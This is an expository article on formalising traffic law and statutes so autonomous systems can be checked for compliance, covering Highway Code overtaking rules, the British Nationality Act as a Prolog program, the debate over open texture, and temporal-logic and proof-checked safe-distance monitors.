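# Formalising laws and social norms so that autonomous systems can be shown to comply

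## The problem and the basic concepts

Formalising a rule means restating it in a language with exact syntax and meaning, so that a computer can check whether a given behaviour satisfies it. Lawyers, logicians and engineers have done this for parts of several statutes and traffic codes, and more recently for unwritten social expectations. Engineers do it because cars, ships, drones and care robots increasingly act without a person in control, and somebody has to be able to show that they follow the rules.

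The British rule on overtaking shows what formalising a rule involves. Under Rule 163, in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, a driver who has passed a slower vehicle should return to the left-hand lane "as soon as you can" but not "cut in". Most drivers understand this easily, but a program judging a recorded overtake could not apply it until somebody supplied a measure of cutting in, a time limit and a list of exceptions.

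Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, turned clauses of the overtaking rules into automatic checks. To check for cutting in, they use a "cut-in clearance", the minimum distance between the two vehicles when the overtaking one starts to return. Rule 163 gives no figure for this distance, but two other rules in the Code could supply one. Rule 168 tells the overtaken driver to drop back to a two-second gap. Rule 126 comes with a table of stopping distances, to which Harper and colleagues fitted the formula 0.300v + 0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v², with the speed v in miles per hour and the result in metres. At 25 mph a two-second gap is about 22 metres and the stopping distance about 17. At 60 mph the gap is about 54 metres and the stopping distance about 71. So a car that returns 20 metres ahead of a van doing 25 mph has cut in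 according to the two-second gap, but not according to the stopping distance.

"As soon as you can" also needs an upper limit, a number of seconds after which a car still in the right-hand lane counts as late. The exceptions to this limit are in different rules. Rule 160 allows drivers to leave the left side to pass parked vehicles, so a car that stays out to get round a second parked van is doing nothing wrong, and Rule 163 has drivers stay in lane when traffic moves slowly in queues. A checkable version might use two values that the Code does not specify, a minimum gap of d metres and a time limit of t seconds. The car must start back towards the left lane only when the gap to the vehicle it has passed is at least d metres and, unless a listed exception holds, must be fully in the left lane within t seconds of the gap reaching d metres.

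Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) also use Rule 163 as their example in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2021 workshop of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems research programme. They argue that driving rules, besides being vague, have many exceptions, conflict with one another in some contexts, and assume a lot of background knowledge. Human learners spend much of their lessons on the special cases, and much of the driving test checks whether they interpret the rules the same way, so an autonomous car needs some substitute for both the lessons and the test.

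The roadmap's other difficulty is that compliance can depend on how other people behave. Under the Code, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, and whether a car meets that rule depends partly on what the other driver does. A designer therefore has to write down assumptions about other road users, and the safety argument weakens whenever someone violates them. Abeywickrama and colleagues deliberately postpone formalisation until researchers better understand what they need to specify.

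### Norms, specifications and open texture

A norm is any rule about what someone or something should, may or must not do. Laws are norms that carry a legal system's authority. Social norms hold because a group accepts them. One example, mentioned in Hart's (1958) *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, is taking off one's hat on entering a church. The Highway Code contains both legal requirements and rules that are not legally binding in themselves. According to its *Introduction*, the "MUST" rules restate legal requirements, and breaking one is an offence. Rule 163 uses only "should". Ignoring it is not in itself an offence, but a court may treat doing so as evidence when deciding who is liable. Anyone who promises that a car "complies with the Highway Code" ought to explain which kind of rule they mean.

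An autonomous system can act with little or no human supervision. Its specification is the definitive description of how it should behave, and engineers build and check the system against it. Formal specifications consist of predicates, basic statements that are true or false of a situation, such as "the car is in the left lane". A checker evaluates these predicates on a trace, a record of the system's states over time. For an overtake, the trace might record each vehicle's position and speed ten times a second.

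Predicates must be true or false, but it is often unclear whether a legal word applies to a case. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases". In the penumbra, somebody must decide whether the word applies. They cannot deduce the answer from the rule, because deduction starts only once the case has a label. Legal theorists call this feature of words open texture. It differs from ordinary vagueness, such as that of "cut in" in everyday traffic, because a word like "vehicle" can seem precise until an unforeseen case arises.

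Lon Fuller's reply to Hart poses a harder problem for programmers. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts Fuller's example of patriots who want to mount a fully working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose, even in the supposedly clear cases at its core. On Hart's view, a programmer can encode the core and pass doubtful cases to a person. If Fuller is right, a predicate can give the wrong answer in a case that looked clear, and nothing in the data will reveal the error.

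People agree fairly well on which words are open-textured. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton and colleagues, 2024) reports an annotation experiment in which average agreement was 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four annotators flagged much the same clauses as a group of 24. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to find such words. Finding them is easier than interpreting them, since annotators who agree that "safe" is open-textured may still disagree about how many metres it means.

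### From legal text to verdict

Getting from a legal text to a verdict takes six steps, each of which can go wrong in a different way: choosing the rule, making it concrete, encoding it, tying its predicates to sensor data, checking the system's behaviour, and presenting the result to a regulator.

Choosing what to formalise involves more than picking a rule number. Harper and colleagues write a separate check for every subject-verb-object clause, and they estimate that one Highway Code rule can easily need five to ten checks. Some clauses can't be checked at all. Rule 163, for example, warns drivers not to assume that they can simply follow another overtaking vehicle, which is advice about the driver's reasoning that no outside observer can measure. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, point out that technical standards for manufacturers,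 such as those for brakes, are far easier to translate into code than the law for drivers, with its "reasonable care and attention". Encoding only what is easy is not enough, however, because a car that meets every standard for its brakes can still brake at the wrong moment.

Concretisation, which means replacing a vague word with a measurable condition, leaves the most room for discretion. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) survey how researchers derive their thresholds from court decisions, statistics of human driving, or what the police tolerate in practice. The choice of source can determine whether a system is judged to comply.

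Harper and colleagues show this with Rule 162, under which the road must be "sufficiently clear ahead" before an overtake. They calculated the distance that a relaxed, a nominal and an aggressive manoeuvre would each require, then simulated a car passing a parked vehicle at 25 mph with another car approaching. In one run the oncoming car started about 58 metres away, and the two came within a metre of colliding. That run failed the relaxed and nominal versions of the check but passed the aggressive one, which required only 40 metres. The simulated car was driving roughly the nominal manoeuvre. A tester who cannot see the car's plans has to guess which threshold applies, and choosing the aggressive one here would mean passing a near miss.

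The usual danger in encoding a rule is what its text leaves unstated. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, discuss a German rule against using the oncoming lane to overtake where there is a solid white line. A human reader supplies the missing facts, for example that the line separates opposing traffic. The formal version has to state them, and it must prohibit overtaking in the oncoming lane without prohibiting all overtaking. When Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1, now an old language model, translate twenty such rules into the programming language Prolog, their best method got fifteen right. Translations are also hard to check. Harper and colleagues know of no practical way to verify theirs except to have people compare it with the original, because the original has no exact meaning that a proof could use.

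Somebody then has to connect the predicates to sensors. Harper and colleagues tried this on public video of a human driver who began to overtake on an apparently clear road. An image-recognition program located the other vehicles, and the researchers estimated distances from their apparent widths. The footage didn't include speeds, so they assumed that everyone was driving at the speed limit. When an oncoming car appeared, the checks switched from pass to fail. They then went back to pass for a few frames before settling on fail, although neither the formal rule nor the situation on the road had changed. The rule's inputs were wrong because the car was small in the picture and light rain had degraded the image.

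The same video shows how the checking step can fail. A slight dip and a bend hid the oncoming car, so the checks passed at the start of the manoeuvre and failed only about six seconds in. A program that ran the checks only as the car pulled out would have recorded a lawful overtake, even though the driver had to abandon it. A program can also make the opposite error and apply checks when they are not relevant. For example, a test for smooth braking will report a failure whenever the car rightly accelerates.

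The last step is interpreting the result. Harper and colleagues sketch the argument a developer would put to a certifier, that a vehicle satisfying every rule expected of a human driver behaves comparably to human drivers and so should be acceptable, "or at least legal". This argument requires the vehicle to satisfy every such rule. A regulator may read a row of passes as a finding that the car drove lawfully, but the passes cover only the clauses that somebody managed to encode, with the thresholds that somebody chose, under one country's traffic rules.

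### Complying and demonstrating compliance

A car may obey Rule 163 on every journey without anyone being able to show that it does. Abeywickrama and colleagues make a similar point about safety, that a system must be safe and people must also be able to see that it is. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, describe verification and validation as gaining confidence that a system is correct relative to its requirements. If the formal requirement is weaker than the law, a car can therefore be shown to meet the requirement and still drive unlawfully.

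Engineers have three main kinds of evidence that a system complies with a formal rule. The first is a proof that no behaviour of a model of the system violates the rule. Model checking produces such a proof automatically by searching all the model's states, although there can be too many for a computer to search. A proof covers situations that nobody thought to test, but it applies only to the model. The second is monitoring, in which a program compares a trace with the rule, during operation or afterwards. Monitoring checks the real vehicle's behaviour on the road, but only on the journeys monitored, and even a monitor that reports a violation as it happens may be too late to prevent it. The third is testing, in which engineers observe the system in situations they choose. Test results do not establish how the system would behave in other situations.

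Chance and colleagues report that some researchers consider proof at design time intractable for complex, highly automated systems and expect these systems to need checking in operation as well. They also describe attempts to combine evidence from different methods. Combining evidence helps catch errors that a single method would miss, but not a badly chosen value of d that the proof, the monitor and the tests all use.

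### Why people formalise only parts of the law

Manas and colleagues found that most research covers a subset of the traffic rules, such as motorway driving or basic signals, largely because of the labour involved. The Highway Code has several hundred rules and guidelines. At five to ten checks each, the total would probably run into the thousands, and each check would need human review. Rules also interact, so the number of combinations grows faster than the number of rules. The text also changes. Under Rule 163 as Harper and colleagues quoted it in 2021, drivers should give cyclists at least as much room as they would a car. The current version adds a guide figure of at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, so a faithful encoding from 2021 would already be out of date.

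Other rules are written for a human driver. Rule 161 requires effective use of all mirrors, and McLachlan and colleagues ask what that means for a car whose sensors detect what is behind it without mirrors. They also raise a harder case, the driver's duty to keep children's seat belts fastened. With no driver, the duty might pass to the car or to an adult passenger. Only a legislator can settle which, so a programmer who encodes either answer is making law.

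The choice of logic also affects what people can formalise. In logic programming, each rule is a conclusion that holds if certain conditions hold, and a computer derives answers from the facts of a case. Temporal logic has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which state the order in which things must happen or how soon. Deontic logic has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, so it can represent what ought to happen separately from what does happen. Overtaking rules draw on all three because they combine timing, duties and exceptions. A formalisation of Queensland's overtaking rules, published in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), uses a deontic logic in which exceptions can override a general rule. The researchers still had to decide what "can safely overtake" meant.

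## Statutes as logic programs

Much statute law consists of definitions. A nationality act, for example, defines who is a citizen, and a benefits act defines who qualifies for a payment. Such definitions translate fairly directly into a logic program, because both consist of a conclusion and the conditions for it. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the classic attempt, in which a group at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into the logic behind the programming language Prolog.

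### How a logic program reaches an answer

The rules have the form "A if B and C", and a rule with no conditions is a fact. In Prolog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, which can stand for any person or date.

The example below uses two sections of the Act, which came into force on 1 January 1983. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom from that day on is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or settled in the country. Section 11(1) deals with people who were already alive. It gives British citizenship to anyone who, immediately before 1 January 1983, was a "citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies" with the right to live in the UK, unless an exception in section 11(2) applies. A cut-down version, which leaves out settled parents, looks like this:

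```
citizen(X, Day) :- acquires(X, Start), on_or_after(Day, Start),
                   not lost(X, Start, Day).

acquires(X, Birth) :- born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, Birth),
                      on_or_after(Birth, 1983-01-01),
                      parent(P, X), citizen(P, Birth).

acquires(X, 1983-01-01) :- uk_and_colonies(X), right_of_abode(X),
                           not excepted(X).

parent(P, X) :- father(P, X).
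parent(P, X) :- mother(P, X).
```

The facts come from a sample consultation that Sergot and colleagues print, about a baby called Peter and his father William:

```
born_in_uk(peter).       born_on(peter, 1983-05-03).
born_in_uk(william).     born_on(william, 1952-03-01).
father(william, peter).
uk_and_colonies(william).    right_of_abode(william).
```

The query `citizen(peter, 1984-01-16)` means "Was Peter a British citizen on 16 January 1984?" Prolog answers it by backward chaining. It finds a rule whose conclusion matches the query, then tries to prove each of that rule's conditions in the same way, until it reaches facts.

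1. Peter is a citizen on that day if he acquired citizenship on or before it and has not lost it since.
2. By the section 1(1) rule, he acquired it at birth if he was born in the UK on or after 1 January 1983 and had a parent who was a citizen at the time. The facts supply his place and date of birth and his father. What remains is whether William was a citizen on 3 May 1983.
3. The section 1(1) rule fails for William, who was born in 1952, so Prolog goes back and tries the section 11(1) rule. William meets both of its positive conditions, which leaves the exception.
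4. Nothing in the program shows that William falls under an exception, so `not excepted(william)` holds. Nothing shows that either of them has lost citizenship. William is therefore a citizen, and so is Peter.

The last step relies on negation as failure, in which Prolog counts "not Q" as true when every attempt to prove Q fails. This is reasonable only under a closed-world assumption, that anything the program cannot establish is false. Negation as failure often suits statutory exceptions, because the general rule stands unless somebody can show that an exception applies. It also makes conclusions provisional. If someone adds the fact that William renounced his citizenship in February 1983, the program can no longer derive that Peter is a citizen.

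Negation as failure can also mislead. Sergot and colleagues warn that it is notoriously difficult to find every legal provision that might bear on a case, and a provision missing from the program counts as one that does not apply. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon notes in *What Makes a System a Legal Expert?* (2012) that the program's "no" means only that it failed to prove citizenship. Deleting the line about Peter's father would change the answer to "no", although Peter's legal position would be the same. The mistake could be dangerous on the road. A program with the condition `not oncoming(Vehicle)` would count the road as clear whenever the oncoming car was out of sight, as it was at first in Harper and colleagues' overtaking video.

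### The British Nationality Act program

Sergot and colleagues chose the Act partly because it was controversial, and they hoped that formal definitions would clarify what people were arguing about. They also chose it because it was easy, since it was relatively self-contained and had no case law yet in the summer of 1983. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The pages left out mostly amend or repeal other Acts, or deal with offences and the Secretary of State's discretionary decisions.

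The full translation came to about 500 rules, too many for the group's microcomputers. By December 1983 about 150 of them, covering how people acquire citizenship, ran on a machine with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group tried the program on a limited number of real and imaginary people and never intended to turn it into a fully working system.

The group translated the Act by trial and error, because later sections kept requiring changes to the formal versions of earlier ones. The first version of section 1(1) concluded only that a person "is a British citizen". Section 1(3), however, applies only to people who are not citizens under the two subsections before it, so the conclusion also had to include the section and the date. "Parent" caused more trouble. Under the Act a man was the "father" only of his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate later if the parents married.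 Whether someone is a parent therefore depends on the date, and the group had to change every rule that used the word. Once there were hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a new section was easy to add.

Discretion was easier to formalise than it looked. Section 3(4) allows the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to treat a twelve-month limit as six years. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule with the normal limit and another with the longer one, which applies only if the Secretary of State decides it should. The program can work out what follows from that decision, but it has no rules for which circumstances are special. They treated vague phrases such as "good character" similarly. The program can assume that the condition holds and give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

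A deeming provision, which tells officials to treat something as true whether or not it is, gave them much more difficulty. Section 1(2) concerns newborn babies found abandoned in the UK. Unless somebody shows the contrary, the law treats such a baby as born in the UK, after the Act came into force, to a parent who was a citizen or settled there. Translated literally, the part about parents becomes a double negative:

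```
not (not born_to_qualifying_parent(X))
```

The inner "not" has to mean that the parents did not qualify, and the outer "not" that nobody has shown this. If both were negations in ordinary logic, they would cancel out, and the rule would require proof that the baby has a qualifying parent, when nobody knows whether it does. If both were negation as failure, the rule would go wrong whenever both parents are unknown. The program could not prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it would count "not born to a qualifying parent" as true. The outer "not" would then fail, and the baby would get no citizenship under section 1(2), which is the opposite of what the section is for.

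The group solved this by replacing the inner negation with a positive statement where possible. "Not born in the UK" became "born outside the UK". "Not born to a qualifying parent" became a predicate that holds only when both parents are known and neither qualifies, so a baby with an unknown parent gets citizenship straight away. Proving that a known parent was not a citizen would have meant defining every way of failing to be one. The group judged the Act too large for that, so they had the program's user supply the answer. They also found that the drafters had made no provision for the baby's citizenship to lapse, as it ought to, if the parents are later identified and neither qualifies.

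Other clauses refer to people who would have become citizens if they had not died or renounced their citizenship. The logic could not express "would have", so the group wrote a parallel set of rules for people who had died before the relevant date but had otherwise met the conditions. They describe this as extremely tedious, and say the main difficulty was working out what the drafter had intended.

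The user had to supply the family's dates and places of birth and also say whether William had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, which is itself a legal question. The program could show which rule made each question relevant and how it derived each answer, so the user could at least see where a doubtful input mattered.

### Leith's critique and the replies

Philip Leith, a computer scientist who had moved to a law school, attacked the whole approach in a 1986 paper called *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. The dispute spread to *The Guardian*, where Robert Kowalski, the leading figure in the Imperial group, defended the approach. Leith (2010) revisits the case in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*.

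Leith's main objection is that Hart's core of settled meaning is largely an illusion. Lawyers on each side argue for the reading that helps their client, and the meaning of the law comes out of that contest. On this view, open texture affects every predicate in the program, including those that look clear. Leith imagines two litigants waving rival printouts at a judge, each claiming that the computer's output shows they should win.

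The evidence comes from Leith and John Morison's interviews with barristers. One barrister said of licensing law that earlier cases had defined every word of the statute, and that clients would pay to argue any tiny point. Another thought very few cases would have the same outcome regardless of the judge. But barristers mostly see cases that people have failed to settle. Nobody hires a barrister to dispute the birthplace of a baby born in a London hospital to two British parents. The interviews are therefore good evidence that litigated law is contested, but much weaker evidence about how rules are ordinarily applied.

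Leith also objects that an encoded rule is static while its interpretation keeps changing, and that designers did not study what lawyers needed. The barristers valued knowing procedure above knowing the substance of the law, and a program full of statutory definitions does not help with procedure. His technical objection, that the logic programmers treat counterfactuals as simple "if … then" statements, is weaker, because Sergot and colleagues say outright that their logic is not adequate for counterfactuals.

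They had also limited their aim from the start to applying rules mechanically to individual cases, and said they had not addressed the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. Kowalski had been less modest elsewhere. Leith quotes his 1980 claim that first-order logic is the only language suitable for representing information, and his 2001 admission that logic programming had not lived up to some of its most ambitious promises. Sergot returned to the dispute in a 2002 portrait of Kowalski and, by Leith's account, rejected nearly all of the criticism.

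Bench-Capon (1994) gives a fuller defence in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, replying to Robert Moles, a legal theorist and colleague of Leith's in Belfast who also argued that law is not rules. Bench-Capon first supposes that Moles is completely right and that a judge may decide a benefit claim however he likes. A programmer can still write a rule that the claimant gets the benefit if the judge hearing the claim finds the claimant deserving. This program is accurate but almost useless. Adding conditions that the claimant must be over 65 and live in the UK produces the usual mixture of fixed requirements and discretion.

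Even the fixed requirements need a judge's agreement. A sympathetic judge might decide that a claimant of 55 in poor health should count as 65. Bench-Capon therefore reads every predicate as if it began "the judge holds that". The program then identifies the issues and what follows from each answer, but the user is responsible for the answers. A judge makes a legal decision with each "yes", while a claimant's adviser predicts what the judge will decide.

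Legislators sometimes want that room for judgement. Bench-Capon, who had worked at the Department of Health and Social Security, describes a benefit for married women who could not do "a substantial amount of their normal household duties". The drafters chose "substantial" so that adjudicators could allow for individual circumstances. Adjudicators then treated similar people very differently. A tribunal also read the phrase more generously than the policy makers had intended, and the government changed the law. A program with a fixed threshold for "substantial" would have been more consistent, but would have removed the flexibility the drafters wanted.

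Bench-Capon concedes that Moles's challenge may be fair against the original Nationality Act program, but explains in the 2012 paper that the program was still impressive because almost everyone knows their own age and place of birth. The same method works badly for American trade secrets law, where the user would have to tell the program whether the information was valuable, whether its owner made efforts to keep it secret, and whether the two sides had a confidential relationship. A layperson can't answer the last question without knowing how courts have decided earlier cases, and that is what they would have consulted a lawyer to find out.

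Leith's claim that law has no usable core is wrong for much of nationality law, where the facts are usually plain. His objection to treating interpretation as finished still holds. Encoding a statute moves many of the hard questions into the program's inputs, where somebody still has to answer them, and answer them again when the courts change their interpretation. Bench-Capon's defence depends on a user who understands this, so it works for a legal adviser's program but not for a car deciding whether to pull out. The car has no such user, and its software has to classify the gap in traffic as safe or unsafe within moments.

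### Status and conduct

The Nationality Act program mostly determines a person's status from events that have already happened, and nobody can disobey section 1(1). Time is fairly simple to represent, because a person acquires citizenship on one date and keeps it until some other event ends it. A rule about conduct can be broken, so its formal version has to represent both what the rule requires and what happened, and still make sense when the two differ.

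The same Act contains an example, which Kowalski discusses in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989). Section 40(5) forbids the Secretary of State to deprive people of citizenship unless satisfied that their remaining citizens is not conducive to the public good. Someone might encode this as an ordinary rule:

```
satisfied(Secretary, X) :- deprives(Secretary, X).
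```

If the Secretary of State had deprived somebody of citizenship, the program would derive from this that the Secretary of State was satisfied, as the rule requires. It would therefore treat a possible breach of the rule as proof of compliance.

Kowalski proposes treating the prohibition as an integrity constraint, an idea from databases. A constraint describes a combination of facts that must never occur, here a deprivation without the Secretary of State being satisfied. The program reports a violation if the record contains that combination. For some prohibitions, a programmer can get a similar effect by adding a condition to the rules that grant the power, so that the program never derives permission to deprive someone improperly. This does not work for provisions such as section 44(2), which frees the Secretary of State from having to give reasons for discretionary decisions, because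 no rule in the program mentions giving reasons. Kowalski leaves open whether positive obligations could also be treated as constraints.

In later work, Kowalski treats obligations as goals that an agent tries to make true, and ranks some outcomes above others so that reasoning can continue after a breach. Other researchers prefer defeasible deontic logic, the kind used for Queensland's overtaking rules. Builders of practical systems often used neither approach. In *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems* (1989), Bench-Capon remarked that much research insisted on deontic logic, while commercial legal systems used only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". One likely reason is that many practical legal questions are about entitlement. The large follow-up project that Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues describe in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications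 in Law* also dealt with entitlement, in this case to a welfare payment called Supplementary Benefit.

### Junction rules for simulated vehicles

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, apply logic programming to driving rules, which are mostly about conduct. Their system is based on Rules 170 to 183 of the Highway Code, which cover junctions. They want human drivers and autonomous vehicles to follow one set of rules that both can use directly, partly for legal reasons. When no human is driving, liability falls mainly on manufacturers and programmers, and the three authors think it fair to hold the vehicle to the standard of care expected of a human driver.

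The rules are written in Logical English, a restricted form of English developed by Kowalski and others that people can read without special training. Its sentences have the form "conclusion if conditions" and translate into Prolog. The vehicles are simulated in NetLogo, a program for modelling many interacting agents. Cars, ambulances and pedestrians share a simulated world with three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. Some of the cars represent human drivers, so they react late and sometimes speed.

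NetLogo enforces only physical limits, for example that two vehicles cannot occupy the same space. Vehicles can drive without the legal rules, much as people can ignore the Highway Code. A vehicle consults the law by querying the Prolog rules about whether it "can" do something, where "can" means "has permission to".

Rule 171 requires a driver at a stop sign with a solid white line to stop behind the line and then wait for a safe gap. In the simulation, a vehicle approaching the sign stops first, then queries the rules for permission to enter the junction once it is next to the sign. The order of events therefore comes largely from when the vehicle makes its query. Sartor and colleagues assume that all sensor readings are correct. They also accept that phrases such as "take extra care" may need common-sense rules that the Code does not contain.

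The system checks for violations with simulated roadside cameras, which Sartor and colleagues call monitors. Each monitor watches a particular stretch of road and detects only what a camera could, such as the colour of the light and a vehicle's position and speed. It records a "potential violation" when a vehicle has a red light and is not stopped. As printed, that rule has no condition about the stop line, so a car still braking towards the line would also count unless the camera's field of view excluded it.

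A second component, the validator, then checks whether the rules permitted the action, using information about the vehicle that the camera lacked. If they did, the violation is "mitigated" and carries no penalty; otherwise it is "punishable". When a car and an ambulance both cross on red, the monitor records the same violation for each. The validator clears the ambulance, because the encoded rules let ambulances cross on red provided they do not directly cause an accident. The car faces a penalty, which for ignoring a traffic sign could be £100 and three points on a driving licence.

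This arrangement avoids the problem with section 40(5), because a breach never counts as evidence of compliance. It does so by treating conduct as a status, so the program classifies what the vehicle has already done, much as the earlier program classified Peter. This is useful for enforcement but cannot prevent a collision. A vehicle can query the rules before moving, but nothing forces it to follow the advice.

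The validator also has the weakness of negation as failure. A violation is punishable if the program cannot show that the vehicle had permission, so an ambulance whose status is missing from the data would be penalised. This in effect puts the burden of proof on the vehicle. The printed rules also provide only for permission, not for excuses. Sartor and colleagues give the example of a driver who speeds in a medical emergency and escapes the fine after explaining. That driver broke the rule but had an excuse, whereas the ambulance had permission all along. Under the printed rules, the driver's violation is punishable unless somebody adds a rule that allows speeding in an emergency.

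## Temporal logic and the safe-distance rule

Drivers have to keep a safe distance for as long as they follow another vehicle, so a program that checks this duty has to judge every moment of a journey. Section 4(1) of Germany's Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) generally requires a gap "large enough that one can stop safely" even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, as translated in *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on checking a language model's driving decisions. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty on which many countries base their traffic law, has a similar rule, and neither text gives a distance in metres. Temporal logic can express "at every moment", but whoever writes the formal rule still has to decide how many metres are safe.

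### Order, deadlines and measurements

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). A checker evaluates a formula at a given moment of a trace:

- `G p` ("always") means that p holds now and at every later moment.
- `F p` ("eventually") means that p holds now or at some later moment.
- `X p` ("next") means that p holds at the next moment.
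- `p U q` ("until") means that q holds now or later, and that p holds at every moment before then.

In LTL, the safe-distance rule is:

```
G (following → safe_distance)
```

The safe-distance rule can be written as `G (following → safe_distance)`, where `G` means "always". It requires a safe distance whenever the car is following another vehicle, so one recorded state in which the car follows too closely makes the formula false. A rule can also state what the car should do next, using `U` for "until". The formula `G (too_close → (braking U safe_distance))` means that a car that gets too close brakes until the distance is safe again. Because recordings end, researchers usually read "always" as "until the end of the recording". The second formula is therefore false if the recording ends while the car is still braking and the distance is not yet safe.

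LTL describes the order of events but not how long they take, which matters when another driver cuts in. The gap is suddenly too short through no fault of the driver behind, who needs time to drop back. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, allow three seconds. They use metric temporal logic (MTL), which attaches a time interval to each operator. `F[0,3] p` means that p holds at some moment in the next three seconds. The operator O ("once") looks back, so `O[0,3] p` means that p held at some moment in the last three. With shorter names for the predicates, their rule is:

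```
G (same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut_in_starts → safe_distance)
```

The rule by Maierhofer and colleagues requires a safe distance to any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last three seconds. The distance must therefore be safe at every moment after the three seconds, but the rule puts no limit on what the car does during them. A car could satisfy the more obvious formula, `G (cut_in_starts → F[0,3] safe_distance)`, by keeping a safe distance for a single moment and then closing up again. On a trace with a fixed time step, a deadline is a number of steps, and *SanDRA* notes that software tools can rewrite such MTL rules in LTL.

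In LTL and MTL, `safe_distance` is simply true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on measured quantities, such as the gap in metres:

```
G[0,T] (gap − required_gap > 0)
```

From the start of the trace until time T, the gap is larger than the required gap. Because the predicate compares a number with zero, a checker can also calculate the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates the rule. Researchers call this margin robustness. Writing r(p, t) for the robustness of p at time t, the main definitions are:

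```
r(f > 0, t)     = f(t)
r(¬p, t)        = −r(p, t)
r(p ∧ q, t)     = the smaller of r(p, t) and r(q, t)
r(G[a,b] p, t)  = the smallest r(p, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b
r(F[a,b] p, t)  = the largest r(p, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b
```

A trace satisfies the rule if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Suppose the required gap is 54 metres and a car records gaps of 60, 57, 52 and 55 metres. The margins are 6, 3, −2 and 1 metres, so the robustness of the "always" rule is the smallest of these, −2 metres.

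This number depends only on the worst moment, so a car that is 2 metres too close for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that is 2 metres too close for an hour. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) lists alternatives, including one that replaces the minimum and maximum with averages. Another problem is that if a rule combines a distance with a speed limit, the "and" compares metres with metres per second, and the result depends on how they are scaled. Even so, a margin is more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict, and some motion planners use STL rules when choosing a path, as in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

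### From abstract predicates to a proved monitor

Albert Rizaldi, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed a definition of `safe_distance` over three papers, dropping some simplifying assumptions each time. Their motive was liability, and Rizaldi and Althoff (2015) argue in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that a car cannot be held responsible for a collision if it is proven to always satisfy the traffic rules. That would follow only if a court accepted the formal rules as a correct reading of the law.

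Rizaldi and Althoff formalised five motorway rules from the Vienna Convention in higher-order logic, which can describe functions, sets and real numbers. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They wanted to define concepts like "overtaking" from what a car records, such as its position, speed and acceleration. They therefore decided against Prolog-style rules like those of the Nationality Act program, which would have taken these concepts as given.

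For the safe distance, Rizaldi and Althoff assumed that both vehicles start braking at the same moment and brake equally hard. Two cars at the same speed then stay the same distance apart until they stop, so any gap above zero counts as safe, even one metre at motorway speed. They acknowledge that in reality there must be a delay between the two drivers' braking, but say they left it out for simplicity.

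Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, allow the two vehicles to brake with different strengths but still assume no reaction time. They define a collision as the follower's front reaching the leader's rear while both brake to a stop. From this definition they derive a minimum gap that a program can compare with the measured one.

Checking only that the follower would stop behind the leader can give the wrong answer, because the two can collide while both are still braking. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is 10 metres behind a truck at 20 m/s, and both brake fully, the car at 8 m/s² and the truck at 4 m/s². The car needs about 56 metres to stop and the truck needs 50, so the car's calculated stopping point is nearly 4 metres behind the truck's. However, the car starts out much faster and would hit the truck after about 1.4 seconds.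 Comparing only the stopping points would make any gap over 6.25 metres seem safe, but the real minimum is 12.5 metres. The 2016 checker has a separate formula for this case.

The three researchers proved in Isabelle that their checker is sound and complete, meaning it returns "safe" exactly when the braking equations lead to no collision. Isabelle then generated a Standard ML program that checked 3.9 million data points from a US highway in under three minutes. Another version accepts ranges instead of exact measurements and returns "safe" only if it can show that every value in the range is safe. When it doesn't return "safe", the data may just be too imprecise.

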